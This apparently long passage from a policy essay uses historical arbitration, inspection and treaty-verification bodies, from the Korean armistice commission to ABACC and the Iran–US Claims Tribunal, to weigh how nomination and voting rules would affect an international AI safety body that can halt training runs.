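In January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Each side could appoint one of the five arbitrators and help to choose the other three. In February, before the tribunal was formed, China refused to take part. The president of the convention's court, a former Japanese diplomat named Shunji Yanai, then had to fill the empty seats.

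The Philippines had appointed a German. Yanai chose a Pole, a Frenchman, a Dutchman and a Sri Lankan, Chris Pinto, who was to preside. Pinto's wife was Filipino, so he stepped down to protect the tribunal from suspicion of bias against China. Yanai replaced him with Thomas Mensah of Ghana, which left the tribunal without an Asian member.

In July 2016 the tribunal ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. The Chinese government called the award null and void. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Liu Zhenmin, attacked how the tribunal was formed. He pointed to Yanai's nationality and his work on security policy for the Japanese government, noted that no arbitrator came from Asia, and questioned whether Europeans understood the region.

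China could have put a Chinese lawyer on the tribunal but chose not to. Its legal objections had little to do with the arbitrators. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, that it had excluded maritime boundaries from compulsory arbitration in 2006, and that the two countries had agreed to negotiate. So the tribunal's composition was not why China refused to take part, though it may have made the rejection easier to defend at home, where a tribunal put together by a Japanese official was easy to criticize.

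Nobody knows whether China would have accepted a similar award from a tribunal it had helped to choose, but the high stakes make that doubtful. Consent is the main confounder here, as in the ICJ figures, where states complied far more often with judgments in cases they had agreed to submit. China had accepted the convention in general but opposed this case from the start. A state that had agreed to a particular AI project, with known hold points, would be closer to the ITER members than to China in 2013.

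### Iran and the nationality of inspectors

Iran's dispute with the IAEA concerns the nationality of inspectors from other countries. Under the usual safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, the state may object to individual inspectors the agency proposes. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 inspectors, reportedly from Western countries that had supported the sanctions. The agency had enough others to continue. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several more, whom news reports identified as French and German. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Argentine head, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors in Iran.

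Both times, Iran was retaliating for what the inspectors' governments had done. The first ban followed sanctions, and the second came days after the United States, Britain, France and Germany led criticism of Iran at the agency's board. Iran had let the same people in before, so it is unlikely that it had just come to see their nationality as a risk. Its right to object to individual inspectors gave it a legal way to remove expertise while still claiming to cooperate.

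A state's fear of spies among inspectors can be justified even when the state is also using it as a pretext. In 1997 Iraq ordered the Americans out of the UN teams that were searching for its banned weapons, and the UN withdrew nearly everyone in response. Iraq was hiding things and had a motive to obstruct the searches, but in 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government.

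Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, Iran promised to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which left out Americans. The United States therefore relied on inspections of a hostile state's nuclear work in which no American took part on the ground. It could check the inspectors' reports against its own intelligence, which most countries cannot do. When President Trump left the agreement in 2018, he complained mainly about its expiry dates and its failure to cover missiles, not about who carried out the inspections.

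Nationality mattered less as the conflict grew. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the whole agency, and the agency's inspectors left in July. Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the attack with a critical report, although he is Argentine. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement over in November, after the agency's board passed another resolution against the country. A safety body in the middle of a military conflict would be unlikely to regain a state's cooperation by changing its members' nationalities.

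### States that obeyed after their own appointee dissented

Libya had occupied the Aozou Strip, on its border with Chad, since 1973. In February 1994 the ICJ awarded the whole strip to Chad by 16 votes to 1. The only dissenter was José Sette-Camara, the Brazilian whom Libya had appointed as its judge *ad hoc*. Libya nevertheless withdrew its soldiers by the end of May, while UN observers watched. It had good reasons to obey, since it had agreed to submit the dispute, had already lost most of a war over the area, and was under UN sanctions for refusing to hand over suspects in the bombing of an airliner.

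Nigeria was slower to comply. In October 2002 the ICJ decided that the Bakassi peninsula, thought to be rich in oil, belonged to Cameroon. Bola Ajibola, the judge Nigeria had appointed, dissented. The Nigerian government at first rejected the decision and complained that the British, French and German judges should have stood aside, because the case depended on treaties their countries had made as colonial powers. In 2006, after UN mediation, Nigeria agreed to withdraw. Britain, France, Germany and the United States signed the agreement as witnesses. Nigeria completed the handover in August 2008.

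The complaint about European judges had some basis, since the decision rested partly on an Anglo-German treaty of 1913. But Nigeria later accepted their three home countries as guarantors of its withdrawal, so the judges' nationality cannot have been an absolute obstacle. The mediation, the security arrangements for Nigerians living on the peninsula and the government's wish for good foreign relations seem to have mattered more.

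Libya and Nigeria both obeyed even though their appointees dissented. Leaders who want to defy an order can use a dissent to justify doing so, but these cases suggest that leaders with other reasons to comply can ignore it. The dissent may even help them show that someone argued their country's case to the end.

### Ireland and the lost commissioner

Ireland's vote on the Lisbon Treaty is evidence about joining. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces the rules, has one member from each state. Its design is a hybrid, because governments nominate the commissioners, who swear not to take instructions from governments. The treaty would have cut the Commission to two-thirds of the number of states from 2014, with the seats rotating among the states. In June 2008, 53.4% of Irish voters rejected it.

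In December, EU leaders promised that every state would keep its commissioner, which the treaty allowed them to arrange by unanimous decision. They also promised guarantees on taxation, military neutrality and abortion. In October 2009 the Irish voted again, and 67.1% accepted the treaty. The leaders formally adopted the rule of one commissioner per state in 2013.

The promise may have won few votes by itself. In a Eurobarometer survey just after the first referendum, only about 6% of No voters gave the loss of the commissioner as their reason, while 22% said they did not know enough about the treaty. Between the two votes, Ireland's banks came close to collapse, which made EU membership look much more valuable. The other guarantees answered fears that were at least as common. But governments plainly thought the seat mattered, since to keep it they gave up a reform they had negotiated for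 years. Smaller states had disliked losing their commissioners long before the Irish vote.

The Irish wanted a commissioner even though that commissioner could not take orders from Dublin, which is encouraging for a hybrid safety body, but they were not facing an order to stop anything. A better test of obedience came in August 2016, when the Commission, with an Irishman among its members, ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. The Irish government did not want the money because it feared for its reputation among foreign investors. It appealed, and collected the money so slowly that the Commission took it to court. By September 2018 it had collected the full sum and placed it in a blocked account, where most of it remained until Ireland lost the case in 2024. Unlike the safety body in the AI example, the Commission could ask a court to fine a government that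 refused.

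## What happened when rival powers supervised agreements through balanced bodies?

In its dispute with Ireland, the European Commission was backed by a court, and Ireland wanted to stay in the EU. Rivals that agree to restrain themselves usually expect each other to cheat and have no court they both trust, so some have given each side an equal share of the supervising body. In Korea, the resulting commission carried out inspections for less than three years. In talks on a nuclear test ban, the rivals never agreed on who should run the body. But a tribunal for claims between the United States and Iran has decided hundreds of cases, and Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other's nuclear plants.

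### Two neutrals from each side in Korea

The armistice of 27 July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea and barred both sides from building up their forces there. They could replace soldiers man for man, up to 35,000 a month, and worn-out weapons piece for piece with the same type. All of this traffic had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, where foreign inspectors could count it.

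The inspectors worked for the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes the commission's early years. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had defended South Korea, named Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China named Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had stayed out of the war, so two allies of the Soviet Union qualified.

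Each of the four countries appointed a senior officer. Below them were 20 inspection teams of four officers, two from each pair of countries. Ten teams stayed at the ports of entry, and ten mobile teams waited at Panmunjom, on the armistice line, to investigate reports of violations elsewhere. The four countries took turns in the chair, and nobody could break a tie of two against two. The four-country commission reported to a military commission of five officers from each side, which also had no umpire.

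On 24 August 1953, North Korea and China made the first serious request, for a mobile team to visit three prison camps in the South where they said the UN Command was obstructing the North Korean Red Cross. The members could not agree on what the investigation showed, so they sent no joint report.

In October the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju, on North Korea's border with China, because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how that was possible, refused at first to send a team, and then complained about the wording of the request. When a team went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found no crates. The Swiss member asked to see the base's aviation log, which might have shown whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice,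 but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not sign it, and again the commission reported nothing.

A fifth member could have broken the tie over Uiju but could not have made the commander open the log. The same armistice allows a rough comparison, because it created a second commission with the same four countries and an Indian chairman. This commission looked after about 23,000 prisoners of war who had refused to go home, and it decided by majority. When it split over its interim report, India sided with Poland and Czechoslovakia. India's vote allowed the commission to reach decisions but did not secure cooperation, and most of the prisoners never attended the interviews at which officers from their own side were to urge them to return. In January 1954 the Indian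 chairman handed the prisoners back to the armies that had held them.

### The hosts' part in the failure

Inspectors in the North faced obstacles besides the Polish and Czechoslovak officers. They had to give two hours' notice and could not see original transport documents, so they could check only the trains the authorities had told them about. Their counts always matched the official figures exactly. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the border town of Sinuiju in November 1953 and saw little more than boxes of apples and some scrap metal. He thought effective control would take about a hundred inspection sites instead of five.

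The South was more open at first. Its ports reported large troop rotations, and inspectors could check them, though Grafström found the UN Command careless with its reports on weapons. From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions like those in the North, and by 1956 the situation was worse. *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), the final report that the head of the Swiss delegation wrote that year, describes massive restrictions at the southern ports. The UN Command wanted to avoid clashes between inspectors and South Koreans, and had handed much of the work at the ports to South Korean services. It also offered inspections from a helicopter in place of checks on the ground. Real could hardly reconcile this with the armistice. He noticed that the Polish and Czechoslovak members almost never complained about it, and supposed that they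 wanted above all to preserve the commission.

South Korea's government had never accepted the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955, its chief of police advised the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully" because he could not guarantee their safety. That January, the UN commander asked Washington to abolish the commission and cancel the limits on reinforcements. Sweden and Switzerland also thought the inspections useless, but they refused America's request to withdraw because doing so would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union.

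On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspections in the South. It accused North Korea of rearming in secret and the Polish and Czechoslovak members of protecting it, and said it had cooperated fully. It pointed out that the North had submitted only 162 reports on weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the South had submitted 1,969. On the evening of 8 June it told the commission that the order would take effect the next day. The four members met after midnight and agreed unanimously to recall every team from both the North and the South. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the suspension broke its terms. A year later the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons.

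The accusations against the North were probably right, since scholars agree that the teams could not inspect properly there. But Real points out that most of the complaints about the Polish and Czechoslovak members predated the summer of 1955. He thinks the main motives in 1956 were military concerns and pressure from the South Korean government. Obstruction by the other side's nominees gave the UN Command a good public reason to end inspections it already wanted to end.

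The commission itself survived, with small delegations that processed reports at Panmunjom. According to Jonsson, South Korea began to value it as a symbol of peace once it no longer stood in the way of rearmament. After communist rule ended in two of the nominated countries, Czechoslovakia and Poland, North Korea forced out their delegations, in 1993 and 1995. An AI safety body that lasted for decades could have the same problem, because a third state that both rivals trust at the start may later side with one of them.

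### One administrator or three

Between 1958 and 1961 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to design a balanced body to supervise a ban on nuclear tests. They planned a worldwide network of detection posts, a control commission of member states to supervise it, and a single chief executive called the Administrator. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the Geneva talks almost clause by clause.

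The Soviet delegation initially wanted every important decision to require the consent of all three powers. It also wanted each country to staff the posts on its own soil, with a single "controller" from the other side. Western governments feared that the Soviet Union would use such rules to block investigations, and the Soviet government feared that the West would control any organisation that decided by majority vote.

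Over two years the two sides found ways around much of this. In April 1959 the Soviet Union took up a British idea for inspections. Each side could demand up to a fixed number of visits a year to the other's territory when instruments recorded a suspicious tremor. The commission would not vote on these visits, so nobody could veto them. In 1961 the West proposed between 12 and 20 visits a year on Soviet territory, depending on how many tremors the instruments recorded, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that more than three would be espionage.

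The negotiators agreed to divide the staff of each post into thirds, made up of Soviet citizens, British and American citizens, and people from other countries. They could not agree on the last third. The Soviet delegation wanted fixed shares for Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries, while the West wanted the Administrator to choose. Countries change sides, which gave the West reason to resist a fixed formula. The Soviet Union had reason to distrust the Administrator's discretion because Western citizens already dominated the secretariats of the main international organisations.

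The three powers agreed that the Administrator's appointment would need the consent of all of them, and they assumed that he would come from an uncommitted country. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, was confident that they could find a suitable person. *Nuclear Test*, a statement by the Australian prime minister (Menzies 1961), quotes him as saying that among three billion people "we shall always be able to find someone". The powers also planned a first deputy from an uncommitted country, with a term that would end at a different time from the Administrator's. This would have helped to prevent the kind of vacancy that later disabled the Appellate Body, although the powers could still have refused to appoint successors.

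On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin withdrew his agreement to a single Administrator and proposed a council of three instead, with one member each from the Soviet side, the West and the neutral states. The three would "act as a single whole", but he never explained how they would decide if they disagreed. In June the Soviet Union told President Kennedy in a memorandum that "there do not and cannot exist neutral men".

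The United States objected that the council could do nothing unless all three members agreed. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, argued in an April 1961 memorandum, reproduced in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, that the council would in effect nullify independent inspection. He also expected the same demand to spread to other disarmament controls and to the UN, where the Soviet Union wanted three people to replace the Secretary-General.

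Under the earlier plan, each power could veto the choice of Administrator but not everything he did afterwards. Under the new one, the Soviet member could veto each action, much like a bloc veto on the seven-seat safety body discussed earlier. An American or Chinese government that wanted influence over a safety body might reasonably ask for a veto over its chief inspector's appointment, but a veto over the inspector's daily decisions would let the body act against a government only when that government agreed.

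The Soviet fear of a single executive had some basis in experience. The Soviet government was furious with the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, over how he had used his powers in the civil conflict in the Congo. Hammarskjöld was Swedish, and the Soviet Union had accepted his appointment, so his conduct seemed to Moscow to prove that a neutral official could become dangerous after taking office.

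The West tried to address this fear. It offered an 11-member commission with four members from each side and three from uncommitted states, and Tsarapkin accepted this makeup. It also offered the Soviet Union a veto over the total budget. On 30 August 1961 the United States proposed that any seven members of the commission could dismiss the Administrator. The Soviet Union and its three allies would then have needed only the votes of the three uncommitted members to remove him. The United States also offered to draw half of each inspection team from uncommitted countries.

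That evening the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it exploded the first device two days later. Experts estimated that the tests had taken at least six months to prepare, so preparations were probably under way when Tsarapkin proposed the council, and the proposal may have been a way to stall. That April, American intelligence agencies had doubted how much Soviet leaders wanted disarmament agreements, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the design of the control body was not the main obstacle by mid-1960, because the two sides had already compromised on so much.

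### How the 1963 treaty avoided the problem

The treaty that the three powers signed in Moscow in August 1963 has no international control body. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Each government could detect most of the banned explosions with its own instruments from outside the other side's territory. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the negotiators had spent years arguing about inspections.

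Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had made a similar offer two days after the first Soviet test of 1961, proposing an immediate end to atmospheric tests with no international controls. Until then, Western governments had always insisted on some international controls, even for a partial ban. That November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all tests, monitored only by national detection systems. The West did not accept relying on those systems alone for underground tests.

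The rivals could do without a shared inspector only by leaving underground tests, which needed one, out of the ban. This weakened the ban considerably, because the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out hundreds of underground tests. Governments that wanted to limit AI training might also look for a rule that each could check alone, but it would be harder to find. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the machines are training or whether a monitoring program works. The safety body in the AI example would look for faults in such programs.

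### Nine judges for Iran and the United States

The January 1981 agreement that freed 52 American hostages in Tehran also created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. The tribunal took over claims by each country's citizens and companies against the other's government, and some disputes between the two governments. Its nine members normally sit in three chambers, each with one American, one Iranian and a chair from a third country, and two votes decide a case.

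*A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* (Charlotin, 2019) counts 581 decisions on jurisdiction or the substance of a claim, of which 320 were decided by a non-unanimous majority. The Iranian members dissented from 263 of the 373 decisions that went wholly or partly for the American side, and accepted only three of the 149 that awarded money to an American claimant. The American members were less partisan, dissenting from 47 of the 210 decisions that Iran won.

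Richard Mosk, one of the American members, observed that Iranian members usually joined an award against Iran only when it was much smaller than the claim. Tehran may therefore have taken such a vote as a sign that it had got off lightly rather than that it was wrong, although Calvert's argument implies that the vote should have carried great weight there. Iran reportedly counted a case as lost if the American side received a single dollar.

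The American and Iranian members usually disagreed, so the chairs from third states decided most contested cases. The American side won 76% of the decisions under the German chair Karl-Heinz Böckstiegel and 33% of those under the Finnish chair Bengt Broms. This gap is limited evidence that the choice of chair matters, because the two men heard different cases. The American member agreed with 19 of the 29 decisions for Iran that Broms chaired. Charlotin also found little difference between the three chambers overall.

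The chair of a three-member chamber needed a second vote and might have to adjust an award to get it. Gunnar Lagergren, the tribunal's first president, noted that many opinions labeled "concurring" were really dissents. Some members probably voted for awards they disliked in order to form a majority. Similarly, a safety panel of one American, one Chinese and one Brazilian engineer might order a shorter halt than the Brazilian thought necessary if the American would vote only for a short one.

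The chairs also came under pressure from both sides. On 3 September 1984, two Iranian members attacked Nils Mangard, a Swedish judge. Commentators often link the assault to an April ruling that let dual Iranian-American nationals bring claims against Iran. The tribunal hardly worked for several months, until Iran replaced the two men. The American member George Aldrich suspected that another chair, José María Ruda of Argentina, later left early because Iranian members verbally abused him. Iran also formally challenged some third-state judges. The American member Charles Brower suggested that, even without threats, a chair may find it hard to keep ruling against the same government. The tribunal put off many of the dual nationals' claims until the 1990s, after tensions had eased.

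Despite all this, the results were fairly even. In 312 final awards, the American side won 167 times and Iran 145 times. By 1998 American claimants had obtained about $2.14 billion, but only $495 million came from contested awards. The rest came from settlements, which the parties reached knowing that the tribunal would otherwise decide. Iran received about $1 billion in claims and counterclaims. Only a few cases between the two governments remained open in late 2018.

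Partisan members may have improved the reasoning. Majority awards averaged about 9,500 words, compared with 3,500 for unanimous ones, and later awards cited the majority awards nearly twice as often. Charlotin suggests that the majority wrote more carefully because it had to answer a dissent. A simpler explanation is that hard cases divided the members more often and required longer awards. Either way, other members still relied on the awards despite the dissents.

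The tribunal is the best evidence here that a rival's nationals can sit on a body that makes costly, binding decisions. Iran disliked many of those decisions and stayed. But it had good reasons to accept the tribunal at the start, because the settlement released much of its frozen money and moved claims out of American courts. Awards to Americans were also paid from the foreign bank account, so Iran had to act only when the balance fell below $500 million and needed refilling. In the 1990s Iran failed to refill it, and a new dispute began.

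### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, and for years they stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Relations improved after civilian governments replaced military ones in the 1980s, and their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which checks that all nuclear material in both countries stays in peaceful use.

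ABACC's website lists a governing commission of four, two from Argentina and two from Brazil, drawn from their foreign ministries and nuclear authorities. Neither country's members can outvote the other's, and there is no member from a third country to break a tie. One Argentine and one Brazilian official share each technical department.

Unlike in Korea, ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil to keep the results impartial, so a state's own nationals do not judge its plants, even as part of a mixed team. In the AI example, Chinese engineers would inspect American runs and American engineers would inspect Chinese ones. Washington would have no American on the team inspecting its runs to reassure it, but it would have its own people inside China's laboratories, which it might value more.

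Mutual inspection leaves room for the deal described earlier, in which two rivals agree to spare each other. The designers of the Brazilian–Argentine system at first accepted this risk. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a participant recalled that the plan for most of 1990 was simply for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other. International safeguards and a new agency entered the discussion only in November. Today the IAEA takes part in the inspections, so a deal between the two countries would not be enough to hide nuclear material.

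The arrangement has lasted 35 years, and ABACC (2026) reported training ten new Argentine inspectors in October. But the agency has had an easier task than the others. Before it began work, both governments had decided that they did not want a nuclear arms race, and both gained from showing this to each other and to outsiders. The agency is not known to have found a serious violation or to have told either country to stop something it badly wanted to do. In 2004, Brazil screened its centrifuges at Resende from view, but the well-known confrontation over access that followed was with the IAEA rather than with Argentina.

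### Blocking, casting votes and motives

| Body | Seats | Could one rival's side block it? | Who held the casting votes? | Did both rivals want it to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission | Two named by each side | Yes | Nobody | Not for long |
| Proposed test-ban council, 1961 | One Soviet, one Western, one neutral | Yes | Nobody | Probably not the Soviet Union by then |
| Claims Tribunal | Three American, three Iranian, three from third states | Not by voting | Third-state members | Enough to stay |
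| ABACC | Two Argentine, two Brazilian | Yes, in its governing commission | Nobody | Yes |

The Korean commission and ABACC had the same division of seats, so a body can work with an even split and no casting vote. Motive explains much of the difference in outcome. North Korea wanted to rearm, the UN Command soon did too, and each could use the commission's deadlocks as an excuse. Argentina and Brazil wanted to be seen complying. The inspectors also had different powers. Inspection teams in Korea included officers whom the suspected side had chosen, and those officers could prevent a common finding. Brazilian inspectors can describe what they saw at an Argentine plant without an Argentine colleague's consent. The inspection quota discussed in the test-ban talks would have had the same advantage, because each power could have used its visits without a vote.

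The Claims Tribunal was the only one of these bodies in which third-state members could settle a disagreement, and they were probably necessary to its success, given how the Iranian members voted. But governments that want an arrangement to work are also more willing to accept casting votes they do not control, so the voting rule may partly reflect that wish. The Soviet Union demanded a veto over every action when it was probably preparing to break off the talks. The money in the foreign bank also helped the tribunal succeed. A safety body that ordered a halt at an American data centre would be closer to the position of the inspectors at Uiju, who needed the base commander's help, unless it controlled something the operators could not do without.

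A casting vote can still be useful when a government is determined to disobey, because it makes the disobedience visible. North Korea never had to reject a finding at Uiju because the commission made none. If blocs could veto a safety body's decisions, a government could likewise continue a dangerous run without defying an order. If third-state members could decide, the government would have to defy an order publicly, and its partners would know what it had done.

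## Can balanced nomination be combined with independent decisions?

A government may accept casting votes it does not control if it helped choose the people who hold them. Many permanent international courts work this way. States pick the judges, and other rules limit what states can do to them afterwards. In *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2022) compared the rules of 24 such courts and reviewed the research on how those rules affect decisions. They recommend no single design, because rules that make judges more independent also make them less accountable to governments. A safety body would face the same trade-off at each step, from naming candidates to announcing the result, but it could borrow different steps from different courts.

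### Nominating and screening candidates

At the European Court of Human Rights, each government proposes three candidates for its seat, and an assembly of national legislators elects one of them by majority. In theory, the government controls who is on the list but not who is elected. In practice, some governments use the list to steer the election. Since 2004 each list has had to include at least one woman, and Larsson and colleagues report that some governments nominate a woman who is less qualified than the man they prefer. Washington could likewise propose one loyal engineer and two weak ones. To prevent this, the electors would need the power to reject a whole list and enough technical knowledge to recognise when they should.

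The International Criminal Court gets a balanced bench without reserving seats for particular countries. In the early rounds of an election, a state's ballot counts only if it includes a minimum number of candidates from certain regions, of each gender and with each kind of legal expertise. A safety body could require every ballot to include candidates from each bloc and some specialists in testing AI models. No member would then owe their seat to a single government. However, the United States could not be sure that an American would win, and it may need that assurance to join.

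Some courts also screen candidates. Since 2010 a panel of former EU judges and senior national judges has assessed every nominee to the EU's court and reported confidentially to governments. Its opinions are not binding, but governments have dropped several candidates after bad reports. A similar panel for the European Court of Human Rights does not interview candidates and has been short of money, and some governments have ignored it. According to Larsson and colleagues, nobody has rigorously tested whether screening makes judges more independent, so the main evidence for it is the nominees it has kept out.

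The choice of screeners matters too. For the court of the Economic Community of West African States, chief justices from countries that do not currently have a judge on the bench rank three candidates for each vacancy. Engineers from countries without a seat on the safety body could rank its candidates in the same way. They might consider a candidate's past employers as well as competence. *The effects of international judges' personal characteristics on their judging* (Maučec and Dothan, 2022) cites research in which former diplomats on international courts showed more national bias than other judges. Screeners could therefore exclude recent government officials, but excluding everyone who has worked for a leading AI company would be harder, because few other people understand the largest models.

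### Filling seats without giving anyone a veto

Governments appoint judges directly or elect them by consensus at 12 of the 24 courts. Seven courts use a majority vote and four a larger majority, while an independent commission appoints the judges of the Caribbean Court of Justice. Consensus lets every government keep out members it considers hostile. It also lets any government empty the body by refusing to agree to anyone, as the United States did to the Appellate Body. Small states can do this too. After the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled against Zimbabwe's seizures of farms, Zimbabwe blocked appointments and reappointments until the tribunal could take no new complaints.

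One safeguard is to keep members in office until someone replaces them, as the EU court's statute does. Scholars have recommended the same rule for the southern African tribunal, but its member states have not adopted it. The rule prevents vacancies, but a government that likes a sitting member may be tempted to prolong that member's term by blocking every successor.

Another safeguard is to let an outsider fill the seats after a deadline. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada (CETA) provides for a tribunal to hear foreign investors' claims. If the two sides fail to appoint its members in time, either party to a financial-services dispute may ask the head of the World Bank's arbitration centre to choose them from a list, according to Lewik's *Investment disputes in financial services*. Canada and the EU accept that choice of outsider, but China might not, because every president of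 the World Bank has been American. The rivals would have to agree on the outsider before a dispute arose.

### Terms and removal

Sixteen of the 24 courts allow judges to seek another term, which gives them a reason to please whoever decides whether they get one. The best evidence that this matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2010 replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. The change applied at once to judges already on the bench. Larsson and colleagues cite a study by Øyvind Stiansen, who found that these judges then became less inclined to favour the governments that had nominated them. Governments had chosen them under the old rules, so better selection cannot explain the drop in bias. At least part of national bias therefore seems to come from renewable terms rather than from the judges themselves, and founders can remove that part by allowing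 only single terms.

Single terms deprive the body of experienced members, although long, staggered terms reduce the loss. Members also need work afterwards. Maučec and Dothan note that young judges on single terms may hope for a later post with their own government. Experts in large AI models tend to be younger than judges, so a safety body would have this problem more often. It could bar former members from government jobs for a few years and pay them in the meantime, but this would put off some candidates.

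The power to remove members can undo their independence. At 14 of the courts, only judges decide whether to remove a colleague, and at the European Court of Human Rights two-thirds of them must agree. Judges may protect a colleague who should be removed, but letting governments decide is worse for independence. Six courts do this, and at the economic court of the former Soviet states, a judge's own government can remove the judge without other governments' agreement. A member who can be removed over a single vote is in effect a delegate, even after swearing an oath to be independent.

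### Who works on the case

In about half of the courts, the panel that hears a case includes a national of the state concerned. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights forbids this. The EU's court allows the judge nominated by the affected state to take part and vote, but does not normally make that judge the rapporteur, who prepares the case and drafts the judgment.

On a safety body, the rapporteur's job may matter more than a vote. The rapporteur decides which tests to run on the American monitoring software, writes up the results and recommends whether to stop, so a faulty report could mislead every member. The body would lose little inside knowledge by giving this job to a third-state member, because an American member could still read the draft and attach comments.

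Under the law of the sea, some disputes about mining the deep seabed can go to special three-member chambers. If the parties cannot agree on the members, each appoints one and they agree on the third. No member may be a national of, or work for, either party. A government could therefore choose a judge it trusts, but not one of its own citizens. No such chamber appears to have decided a case. Barring nationals might also secure less independence than it seems to, because the records of judges *ad hoc* and Puig and Strezhnev's experiment suggest that people lean towards whoever appointed them.

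The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in 2009. It ruled that governments could no longer appoint a judge *ad hoc* in cases brought by individuals, and that judges from the accused state must stand aside. Most members stayed, though Venezuela announced in 2012 that it was leaving, after years of quarrelling with the court over rulings. So a court can take away national seats after states have joined, at least where those states are not rivals.

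### How many votes should stop a run?

In the seven-seat example, a body that needs four votes to act halts 89.6% of real dangers and 2.8% of harmless runs when the rivals' members vote as delegates on opposite sides. A founder who is most worried about accidents might lower the requirement to three votes.

The two Chinese delegates then cast two of the three votes needed to stop any American run, so one third-state member's vote is enough to stop it. Each of the three independent third-state members detects a real danger 80% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. But each also raises a false alarm on a harmless run 10% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

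If 30 of 100 runs were dangerous, a three-vote rule would catch about three more of them than a four-vote rule, but would also stop 17 more harmless runs. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is more than about six times as bad as stopping a harmless one. If only one run in 100 were dangerous, the three-vote rule would stop about 250 extra harmless runs for every extra dangerous run it caught. Its halt orders would also be easier to dismiss. With 30 dangerous runs in 100, they would be right 61% of the time, compared with 93% under the four-vote rule.

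Delegates cause nearly all of this damage. If all seven members were independent, a three-vote rule would halt 99.5% of dangerous runs and only 2.6% of harmless ones. If only the Americans sent delegates, the body would halt 94.2% of dangerous runs instead of 73.7%.

A lower threshold also guards against a deal between the two rivals not to halt each other's runs. Under a three-vote rule, the three third-state members can still order a halt if they all agree, which they would do for 51.2% of real dangers.

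The founders could instead let the four American and Chinese members speak but not vote. The three members from third states would decide by majority vote.

| Rule for halting | Opposed delegates: dangers halted | Opposed delegates: harmless runs halted | Delegates with a deal: dangers halted | Delegates with a deal: harmless runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of seven votes | 89.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
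| Three of seven votes | 99.2% | 27.1% | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| Two of three third-state votes, rivals' members speak only | 89.6% | 2.8% | 89.6% | 2.8% |

Taking away the rivals' votes matters only if they strike a deal, but in that case the effect is large. Washington would still hear from its own member, and could learn a lot if that member saw the evidence and told it the fault was real.

The figures assume that the speeches have no effect. If an American engineer's explanations helped the third-state members to recognise 85% of real dangers and limit false alarms to 7% of harmless runs, the panel would halt 93.9% of dangers and 1.4% of harmless runs. If skilful advocates confused them instead, and the two rates became 75% and 15%, the panel would halt 84.4% of dangers and 6.1% of harmless runs. The rivals' members would have reason to confuse the third-state members, who would not have time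 to check everything they were told, so the panel would need its own engineers.

Great powers may refuse to sit on a body where they cannot vote. A milder form of bloc voting might satisfy them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, describes the council of the International Seabed Authority, whose members sit in groups called chambers. Important decisions need a two-thirds vote of the council and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. If a bloc could similarly stop a halt only when most of its members voted against it, seven independent members would halt 82.6% of real dangers, compared with 37% if every bloc had to support the halt. Under either rule, though, two American delegates who always vote no can block every halt.

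Forethought also describes the early rules of Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites. Important decisions needed the American vote plus another 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could reach without any European support. To stop blocs from using delay as a veto, a safety body could adapt this rule so that a bloc's objection to a halt lapsed after ten days unless the bloc had produced evidence that the run was safe.

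### Who picks the third-state members?

If three people hold all the votes, states will fight over who gets appointed. One partisan member can change many results, and Dyevre's study suggests that even honest members may lean the way their home governments do.

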